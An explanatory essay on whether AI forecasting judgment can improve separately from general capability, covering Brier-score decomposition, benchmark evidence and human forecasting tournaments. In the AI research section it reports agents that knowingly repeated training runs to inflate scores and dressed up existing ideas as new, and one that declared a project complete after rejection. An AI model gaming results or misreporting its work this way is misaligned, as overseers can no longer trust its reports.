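# Can good judgment be trained into AI systems separately from raw capability?

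## Judgment, capability and what separating them would mean

Judgment is the ability to use the available evidence to estimate probabilities accurately and reach sound conclusions under uncertainty. Psychologists measure it in people mostly by comparing their forecasts with what later happened, and AI researchers now do the same with language models. Because those models have become better at nearly everything, it is hard to tell whether judgment is a separate ability or improves whenever a model does. The answer matters to anyone who wants better advice from AI systems but worries about what else more powerful systems can do. Improving judgment separately would let developers offer better advice without the improvements in hacking and other abilities that would otherwise come with it.

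Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two models from September 2026, both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. One of the firm's tests, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon got 50% of these questions right and Astra 63%, but that Argon's hallucination rate was only 15%, against 51% for Astra. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore gave 50 right answers and 7 or 8 wrong ones, while Astra gave 63 right and about 19 wrong. Someone who relied on a definite answer would have been misled about one time in eight by Argon and nearly one time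 in four by Astra.

Argon's low hallucination rate is a sign of judgment, but it also reflects plain caution, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Argon also got 5 points fewer right than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It may now withhold some correct answers, though this is only a guess because much else changed between the two models. The equal index scores also partly depend on hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the components of the index, and the firm attributed part of Argon's gain to its lower hallucination rate.

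The pattern continues in newer models. On a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which the firm considers comparable in overall intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's rate was also 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained 5 points on the firm's Intelligence Index in November, but its hallucination rate rose to 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model can evidently become more capable overall while getting worse at declining to answer when it does not know.

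### Judgment, knowledge, research and decisions

Knowledge is the information a person or a model has already stored. Astra had more knowledge than Argon, but Argon was better at recognising what it did not know.

Research skill is the ability to find new evidence. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a forecasting question can be hard. A question has "research difficulty" if better information would help, and "judgment difficulty" if some forecasters would do better than others with the same information. They add that research and judgment can partly replace each other. Someone who looks up how often earthquakes have struck a region needs less intuition about earthquakes, and someone who reasons well about a government's interests may predict its next step without finding any statement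 of it. This overlap complicates measurement, since a model that forecasts better may only have searched better. The obvious remedy is to give every model the same evidence.

Decisions depend on goals as well as judgment. Two ministers who agree that a town has a 10% chance of flooding next year may still disagree about building a wall, because one of them minds the cost more. Judgment in the narrow sense is the ability to estimate that 10%. In everyday speech, "good judgment" often includes the choice about the wall too, which is much harder to score.

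### Why researchers use forecasts, and what forecasts miss

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe two main standards for evaluating judgments. Correspondence is agreement with the facts. Coherence is agreement with the rules of logic and probability. Someone who thinks a war is more likely than "a war or a famine" is incoherent, whatever happens. When there are no facts to check against, as with a judge's sentence, researchers use consistency (similar cases should get similar judgments) and discrimination (dissimilar cases should get different ones) instead. In one study that Mellers and colleagues cite, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure from written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. Researchers can detect this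 inconsistency without knowing what happened to the patients, but a doctor who answered 50% every time would pass the same check without distinguishing between patients.

Forecasting has practical advantages over other tests of correspondence. The outcome hasn't happened yet when the forecaster answers, so nobody can look it up or memorise it. Once it has happened, graders can score the forecast without agreeing with the forecaster's reasoning or with each other's politics.

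Forecasting accuracy leaves out much of what people mean by good judgment. Forecasters answer questions that someone else has chosen, but choosing which questions to ask is also a skill. In one exercise that Mellers and colleagues used, a patient very probably has a certain disease, and a scan is available, but no result could change which disease is most likely. A doctor who orders the scan makes an error of judgment even if all the doctor's probability estimates are accurate. Judgment also covers questions of value, such as how to weigh a present benefit against a future one, which no outcome could settle.

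Many factual questions never resolve either. For example, nobody observes what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. Researchers also have to leave out questions that are too vague or take too long to resolve. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions, asking for ones that would resolve within about three months. They kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and any question that their checks did not rate as clear and certain to be resolvable. A high score on such a set is good evidence of how well a system answers short-term questions with clear answers, but applying it to a question like "how will this technology change the balance of power over twenty years?" requires extrapolation.

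### The Brier score

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so researchers score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

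The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states the probability f. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and (f − q)² is smallest when f equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap is not one, because a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a gap of 0.42 from forecasting 70% and only 0.30 from forecasting 100%.

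In real life q is unknown, and each question yields a single outcome that depends heavily on luck. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a sound forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking models about simulated worlds, including a city, a strategy game and an epidemic. They paused each simulation, described its state to the model, and then ran it forward about 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurred gave them a close estimate of q, so they could directly compute (f − q)², which they call the excess Brier score.

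The formula also has a weakness. A forecast of 5% when the true probability is 0.5% exaggerates the danger tenfold, but the penalty is only 0.002, the same as for a forecast of 54.5% when the true probability is 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore used a different proper score for rare events, based on logarithms, which penalises such errors more heavily.

One can split the Brier score into parts that correspond to different faults:

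Brier score = uncertainty − refinement + calibration.

To compute them, one sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, so lower is better here too. Refinement, which some researchers call resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is high when the forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

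For example, a forecaster might say 90% on 50 questions, of which 40 resolve yes, and 10% on another 50, of which 10 resolve yes. Half of the 100 questions resolve yes, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two groups have frequencies of 80% and 20%, each 0.3 away from the overall 50%, so refinement is 0.3² = 0.09. The stated probabilities are each 0.1 away from the frequencies, so calibration is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17.

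Replacing every 90% with 80% and every 10% with 20% corrects this forecaster's overconfidence and lowers the score to 0.16. Such recalibration needs no new information about the questions, only a record of past errors and some reason to expect the same errors again. Someone who says 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated, because half the events happen, but scores 0.25. Good calibration by itself is therefore worth little. Most of the difference between the two forecasters' scores comes from refinement, which recalibration cannot supply.

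Real models show the same split. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested four models by pastcasting, which means forecasting questions that have already resolved using only information from before the outcome. Their 1,417 questions came from the set that Bosse and colleagues had built. Each model first did its own research in a frozen archive of web pages. In a separate trial all four worked from the same ready-made research summaries and could not search. (With real forecasts the three parts add up only approximately, because the probabilities within a group differ a little.)

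| Model | Brier, own research | Calibration | Refinement | Brier, same evidence | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

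When the models did their own research, Grok was the best calibrated of the four and the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who gives London's average chance of rain every day and never looks at a radar. Opus had the best overall score, but Gemini overtook it when all the models had the same evidence, which suggests that Opus's lead came largely from research. The trial doesn't fully separate research from thinking, because agents also think between searches, and removing the searches removes some of that thinking.

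The right-hand columns come closer to measuring judgment itself. GPT-5.4 sorted the events almost exactly as well as Gemini (0.068 against 0.069). Nearly all of the difference between their Brier scores came from calibration, so a numerical correction might have removed most of it. Raising refinement on fixed evidence is harder, so anyone who says that a method "improves judgment" should say whether it improves calibration or refinement.

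### General capability and how to measure it

General capability is what a model can do across many kinds of task, and broad benchmark scores summarise it. The idea has empirical support, because models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

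The group condenses these results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

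1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope, the expected score climbs from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. Epoch AI estimates all the values jointly from the published results and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

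Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test, and the two share some limits. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field, and developers can inflate the score by optimising for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so ten points should in theory mean the same advance anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do with IQ.

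Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores, and offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks and developers can only raise that ability, so judgment could not be trained separately. In a "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. Judgment could then be trained separately, but someone would have to fund that work. The article leans slightly towards the contingent view because of a second, much weaker dimension, which distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models as good at computer tasks and less good at vision and mathematics. The statistical significance of this second dimension is borderline, and the article makes only modest claims about it.

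Bosse and colleagues, by contrast, call forecasting itself a robust measure of general intelligence. Their results mostly fit that description, with stronger models scoring better. The one exception is that GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018, where lower is better), though it was worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

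### Three claims and their tests

The claim that judgment can be improved separately from capability may mean one of three things. The most modest is that judgment can improve while the model stays fixed, for instance through a different prompt. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same research summaries under two prompts, and it scored 0.141 when the prompt only asked for a probability and 0.129 when the prompt included advice on forecasting (lower is better).

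This claim should be tested on different kinds of questions, because a method can raise a score by exploiting a quirk of one question set. Only 29% of the questions Bosse and colleagues wrote resolved yes, while the models they tried gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%. A prompt that simply lowered every forecast would probably have looked like an improvement in judgment on those questions, but it would have made forecasts worse on a set where most answers were yes. Performance can also vary a lot between settings. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on questions of middling probability, and 17 beat the base rate (how often similar events had occurred in other simulated worlds) in the city simulation, but none did in the strategy game.

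There is some evidence that people's good judgment carries over from one kind of task to another. Mellers and colleagues gave laboratory tasks to superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% of large geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The tasks had little in common with geopolitical forecasting: putting numbers on phrases such as "almost certain", choosing which evidence to collect, and solving textbook probability problems. Superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students on all of them. But they were also more intelligent than the average forecaster, so the result doesn't show that what carried over is separate from intelligence.

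A bolder claim is that judgment can improve *faster* than other abilities. This is hard to assess literally, because a Brier score and an ECI have no common unit for comparing rates of improvement. A comparison at equal general capability avoids the problem by testing whether, among models with the same ECI, those that received the treatment forecast better. Where no experiment is available, researchers can look for differences in forecasting that the ECI doesn't explain. Lee and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark rose closely with the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and also agreed closely with scores on two other forecasting benchmarks. They then statistically removed what the ECI could account for. If there is a forecasting skill apart from general capability, a model that does better than its ECI predicts on one forecasting benchmark should tend to do so on another.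 The remaining correlations were positive, but both confidence intervals included zero, so a separate skill is possible but unproven.

The strongest claim is that judgment can improve with no effect on other abilities. "Separable" has that meaning here, except that the other abilities need only stay roughly unchanged. To test the claim, researchers have to run other benchmarks before and after the treatment and report each result, because gains and losses can cancel out in a single summary number. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, the model gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index and lost 3 on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. The loss came mostly from a 14-point fall on one test, in which the new model more often left out key facts. Researchers should also say beforehand how large a change counts as "roughly unchanged", since a small benchmark will often show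 no significant difference simply because it is small.

A training method might improve every ability but improve judgment the most, in which case the bolder claim would hold and the strongest one would fail. That would be enough for a developer who only wanted better forecasts, but not for someone who wanted good advice without adding to dangerous abilities. For that purpose, the panel has to include the dangerous abilities.

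## Theoretical arguments for and against separation

Whether developers can improve judgment without improving dangerous abilities depends partly on how much the two have in common. If estimating the chance of a war takes the same skills as designing a chip, a method that improves one will probably improve the other.

### Understanding the world and building technology

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that there is an important difference between skills in "understanding", such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and skills in "building", such as coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but isn't confident, that the world would be safer if AI got better at understanding relative to building, because better understanding might stop some new technologies from causing accidents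 or falling into the wrong hands.

Finnveden sees four differences between building technology and understanding the world. Builders usually get better feedback, since a program either runs or crashes. Precise mathematical models are easier to make and more helpful in technology. Technology also tends to be specialised and modular, so an engineer can improve one part without knowing the whole, whereas understanding a country's politics means combining untidy evidence from many fields. Finally, technology is less political, so people trying to understand the world more often have to correct for political bias. Finnveden concedes that each difference has exceptions, but claims that they hold often enough for different methods to work best for each kind of work, which may let developers advance one ahead of the other.

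The argument for separation requires methods that help understanding much more than building. It is not enough for the two tasks to differ. Surgeons and pianists do very different work, but a drug that steadied their hands would help both.

Whether judgment can be trained separately depends most on feedback. Finnveden expects research on supervising AI where people can't easily check its answers to favour understanding over building, because understanding has more such cases. But some forecasts get feedback quickly. Questions about next week's news resolve next week, and AI systems can write and resolve thousands of them. Some parts of building also get feedback slowly. A laboratory that commits to a new research direction may wait months to learn whether it chose well. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, points out in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI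 Intellectuals* that even coding has qualities that are hard to verify, such as elegance and ease of maintenance, and that models have been improving at these too. The feedback available therefore depends more on how quickly a question can be resolved than on whether it involves understanding or building. A method for learning from poor feedback would probably help with the slow parts of building as well.

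Whether a field has precise models doesn't cleanly divide the two sides either. Epidemiologists have equations for the spread of a disease, but nobody has a formula for which training method will improve a language model. Even when engineers have a good model, they must judge how far to trust it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a benchmark in which an agent receives an unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it, and a budget for four experiments. The agent must estimate the material's properties with 95% intervals. The simulator may omit some real physics, and the agent isn't told. When physics was missing, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at default settings. This is an engineering task, but success depends on weighing evidence, and two of the strongest general models did best.

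Modularity has a similar exception. Engineers can divide a product into parts, but deciding which product to build is as messy as many policy questions because it involves costs, rivals and customers.

Political bias is the easiest of the four to separate from capability, but correcting it may improve judgment the least. A method that stops a model from slanting its answers about immigration should have little effect on its code, so developers could probably use it with few side effects. It would also do little to improve forecasts of earthquakes or company profits.

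Finnveden adds the condition that the work should last. He thinks it is easy to improve AI forecasts in the short run, but expects much of that work to stop mattering within a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's name for the repeated finding that general methods using more computing power overtake methods that build in human expertise. The other is that companies have strong incentives to do some of the work themselves, such as making models into better agents, and have far more money for it. Finnveden therefore favours projects that become more productive as computing power grows, such as generating forecasting questions automatically. The gain that Gemini 3.1 Pro got from forecasting advice in the trial by Liptay and colleagues is less durable, since a later model may follow the same advice unprompted.

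Work that companies neglect may be fairly easy to find. Gooen argues that few people care about highly accurate intellectual work, and that the most popular intellectuals are better at marketing than at research. The bitter lesson is a bigger problem for separation, because methods that keep working as compute grows tend to be general, and a general method for learning or reasoning would probably improve coding too. Training on automatic forecasting questions avoids this problem only if it improves forecasting and little else, which theory alone can't establish.

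### The problem of scarce data

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, raised a different problem in response to a proposal that wise AI advisers would recommend against an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI. Today's models learn much less from each example than people do, and make up for it with far more examples. So they can become superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback are plentiful, but they lag in philosophy and long-term strategy, where good advice would be most valuable.

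Dai asks whether good judgment there requires models that learn as efficiently as people. If so, anyone who achieved it would also make AI better at learning everything else, including dangerous things. He also asks how anyone could then keep work on judgment from succeeding before other fields, such as AI alignment, are ready for it.

A small calculation shows how scarce the data can be. Suppose a series of independent events each have a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When an event happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.07. When it doesn't, the better forecaster's score is higher by 0.13. The average advantage per question is

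0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

Luck is much larger than this. The difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. For the expected advantage to reach two standard errors, the number of questions must be about

(2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340.

Someone who forecasts the daily news can collect 340 outcomes in weeks, but history doesn't contain 340 independent shifts in the global balance of power. A model that learns only from outcomes therefore has too few examples of such shifts to learn from.

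The objection is weaker for calibration than for refinement. Correcting general overconfidence may require fitting only one or two numbers, which takes far less data than learning which wars are likely. The objection also depends on models lacking the skill, when they may have it but fail to use it. Finnveden expects models to start with some understanding of strategy and policy from the text they trained on, so part of the work would be drawing out what they already know, which might take only a little feedback.

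The proposal's author agreed with Dai that good judgment would not outpace other abilities by default, and suggested two ways to make it do so without more efficient learning. Developers could invest heavily in curated data and feedback on good reasoning about vague questions, though he had no examples ready. They could also build extensive scaffolds, the programs around a model that direct its searches, prompts and repeated runs. He thought such systems carried less risk of directly improving the underlying model.

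Curated feedback requires curators who can recognise good reasoning when no outcome shows who was right. If they can't, the model will learn their mistakes. Finnveden has a partial solution for forecasts more than a year ahead, which have no outcome data to train on. Researchers could use questions that resolve within 1 to 12 months to find out which kinds of argument work, then teach those to long-range forecasters. He wants people to be able to understand the lessons, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly", because nobody could tell whether an incomprehensible prompt would still work on longer-range questions. Researchers could also train a model only on old text and ask it about the decades that followed. Both ideas assume that reasoning which works in one period or over one timescale also works in another, and there is little data on whether it does.

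Scaffolds leave the model unchanged, but someone who wants to build a weapon can use the model and scaffold together. A scaffold that makes a model check its evidence before concluding could help a weapons researcher as much as a diplomat. The reply also leaves Dai's question about timing open.

Models have started to learn more from little experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that they struggled to do so on EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. A board game has fixed rules and quick results, so this is still far from long-term strategy. If the trend continues, though, AI will probably learn efficiently before work on judgment makes it do so, which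 makes Dai's worry less pressing. The trend would also make separation harder, because any judgment that came from more efficient learning would come with other abilities.

### Judgment as a capability

A method that improved only judgment could still help people build things faster, because they use judgment to decide what to try. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and 5 of them usually produce something useful. If a better adviser raises that to 10, the laboratory gains as much as it would from doubling its computing power. Better judgment would also help an investor choose between companies or a criminal choose between targets, and a coding benchmark would not measure any of these gains.

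Gooen doubts that strategy makes so much difference. He suggests, using illustrative figures, that improving an organisation's big-picture strategy by 20% might add only 0.5% to its profit growth, because most of its success depends on execution or on advantages such as a monopoly. He argues that an AI adviser twice as good as the best human intellectuals might excel at ranking research projects but not necessarily be able to carry them out.

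Gooen's argument is less reassuring now that AI agents can do much of the engineering. As execution gets easier, the choice of what to execute limits projects more. The argument also implies that we should expect less benefit from better judgment, as well as less danger. Anyone who expects the benefit without the danger has to believe that judgment does more to prevent rare, very harmful mistakes than to speed up everyday work. Finnveden believes something like this, since he attributes most of the risk of human extinction to "unforced errors" that hardly anyone in power wants to make.

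### Evidence from AI research

Current agents can do competent engineering without good research judgment. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering by themselves but made almost no progress on the research questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

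Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures partly to poor judgment of what would merit publication, trouble backing out of dead ends and weak awareness of resources. According to R&D World, each agent had a budget of $3,000, but one run ended at $1,130 and the other at $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol instead used the full $3,000 in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. These failures show that engineering can advance without judgment, but not that judgment can advance without engineering.

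*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to invent a new post-training technique, a way to refine a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a generous assessment. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

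Both agents also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck, and their write-ups made existing ideas look new. Better judgment might not have prevented this, because the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

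Poor execution was also part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training, but still didn't fully match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, though giving up on a good method after a few bad results may also be an error of judgment.

The company Prime Intellect ran a research experiment with several recent models and found gaps between them at every stage, including which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. This fits the view that research judgment grows with general ability, but a comparison between models can't show whether judgment and ability can improve separately. All these findings may also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant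 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, isolated research judgment by leaving out the execution. They prepared 500 tasks in four areas of AI research, divided equally between four decisions:

- which research direction will gain momentum;
- which bottleneck is holding a field back, and what removing it would make possible;
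- how to rank several research options;
- which conference suits a project.

The models could consult only papers from before a cutoff date, usually the end of September 2025. Tian and colleagues compared the answers with reference decisions based on later research. They tested four models, alone and inside three agent scaffolds that could search the earlier papers. They also estimated how persuasive a human reviewer would find each answer. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

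| Model | Agreement with later research, alone | With scaffolds | Persuasiveness, alone | With scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.619 | 0.641 | 0.688 | 0.744 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.586 | 0.640 | 0.503 | 0.562 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.601 | 0.636 |

The scaffolds made all four models more persuasive, but only GLM-4.6's answers came much closer to matching later research. In one case, an agent scored 0.892 for basing its answer on the evidence but only 0.200 for agreement with later research. It had ranked a project on evaluating embodied AI (such as robots) last because the tools were immature, whereas the reference answer treated that gap as the top priority.

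Tian and colleagues then added a check between gathering the evidence and making the decision. On bottleneck questions, for instance, the agent had to distinguish the observed failure from its immediate mechanism and its underlying cause. Agreement with later research rose by 0.028 and a score for factual accuracy rose by 0.051, and neither confidence interval included zero. This supports the modest claim that judgment can improve while the model stays fixed. However, the improvement was in judgment about AI research, which a cautious developer might not want to speed up. The benchmark also rewards agents for predicting what researchers did next, so an agent that correctly predicted a worthless trend would score well.

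Predicting the results of particular experiments would be a better test, because those results don't depend on fashion. Tian and colleagues cite several recent benchmarks for predicting scientific results, including one on natural science experiments. The heat benchmark that Clark describes includes a small task of this kind, in which the agent must predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. An agent that could predict the results of AI experiments would save a laboratory much of the cost of running them, which would directly speed up AI research.

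### Evidence from business

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested judgment about business ventures before anyone knew the outcomes. They used GPT-5 to write anonymous summaries of 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each LLM predicted which project in every pair would raise more, and judged each pair twice, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons between them, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. Csaszar and colleagues published the predictions online before the fundraising ended.

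| Forecaster | Rank correlation with outcome | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |

Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically clear (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063), because 30 projects is a small sample. Still, a tool that orders four out of five pairs correctly would be valuable to almost anyone choosing what to build, whether or not the product is dangerous.

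The tournament also offers some evidence that judgment can diverge from other abilities. Csaszar and colleagues compared the accuracy of 19 models with their scores on three benchmarks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy. Scores on a coding benchmark accounted for 9% and scores on a test of broad knowledge for 4%, and neither of these two relationships was statistically significant. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the models tested, despite scoring high on most common benchmarks.

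Luck may explain some of this. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 other projects, the new ranking of the models correlated with the old one at about 0.54. Some differences between the models therefore seem real, but one tournament doesn't measure them precisely.

### What experiments should show

If Finnveden is right, then among models of equal general capability, methods designed to handle slow feedback or political bias should improve forecasts and policy analysis more than coding. They should also work on the next generation of models. A prompt that helps one model but not its successor would show that judgment can improve without changing the model, but it would not meet his condition that the gains last.

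If Dai's worry is justified, methods that take little compute should help mostly with short-term questions that have many precedents, and much of the gain should come from calibration. Refinement on questions with few precedents should barely change. If a method did improve it, the model should also have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks, such as a new board game, from a few attempts. A large gain in refinement on questions with few precedents, with no change in how well the model learns other things, would count strongly against Dai's worry. Measuring that gain would take hundreds of resolved long-term questions, which probably means testing models trained only on old text.

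If better judgment speeds up research, ordinary benchmarks may miss the effect. A model with better judgment might write code no better than before but waste fewer experiments. Researchers could test for this by giving agents with and without the judgment training the same research problem and computing budget. If the trained agents achieved more despite equal coding scores, the training would have raised a capability that the coding benchmark didn't measure.

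## Controlled experiments on people: training and teams

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on people, giving some forecasters a short lesson in judgment and comparing them with others who had none. The largest took place in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services.

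### The tournament

Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who made forecasts and took part in experiments.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, in which 199 questions closed. The volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and first spent about two hours on psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. Those who forecast on at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy.

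In the first year, 1,593 volunteers stated probabilities directly, while others traded on prediction markets. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,593 to receive no training, training in probability or training in imagining scenarios. They also randomly assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. This made nine groups of about 177 people. Because assignment was random, the groups should have started out about equally intelligent and well informed.

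In the second year, the researchers kept only two training conditions, probability training and no training, and had people work alone or in teams of up to 15. They also put the 60 best performers from the first year, the original superforecasters, into five elite teams.

The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors on every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the version used so far, so a forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.02 instead of 0.01.

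### Less than an hour of training

The first modules took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for comparison classes (sets of similar past events that supply a base rate), to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to consider more possible futures and to check that their probabilities added up. The project merged the two in the second year, and from the third year arranged the lessons under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

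- **C**omparison classes
- **H**unt for the right information
- **A**djust and update forecasts when appropriate
- **M**athematical and statistical models
- **P**ost-mortem analysis of past forecasts
- **S**elect the right questions to answer (later, the right amount of effort for each)
- **K**now the power players and their preferences
- **N**orms and protocols of institutions
- **O**ther perspectives
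- **W**ildcards, accidents and other surprises

The module never took more than an hour. The table shows the average scores of people who worked individually and answered more than 30 questions in a year. Lower scores are better. The questions changed every year, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Year | No training | Probability or combined training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
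| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Mellers and colleagues were most impressed that the benefit of such a short lesson lasted through forecasting seasons of 8 to 10 months, but forecasters could reread the module at any time, so this doesn't show that people remember a single lesson for that long. Newcomers in the second, third and fourth years gained 10%, 3% and 7% from training, but none of these gains was statistically significant by itself. Returning forecasters gained more, 13% in the second year and 9% in the third, perhaps because they had more practice or because keener people were more likely to return.

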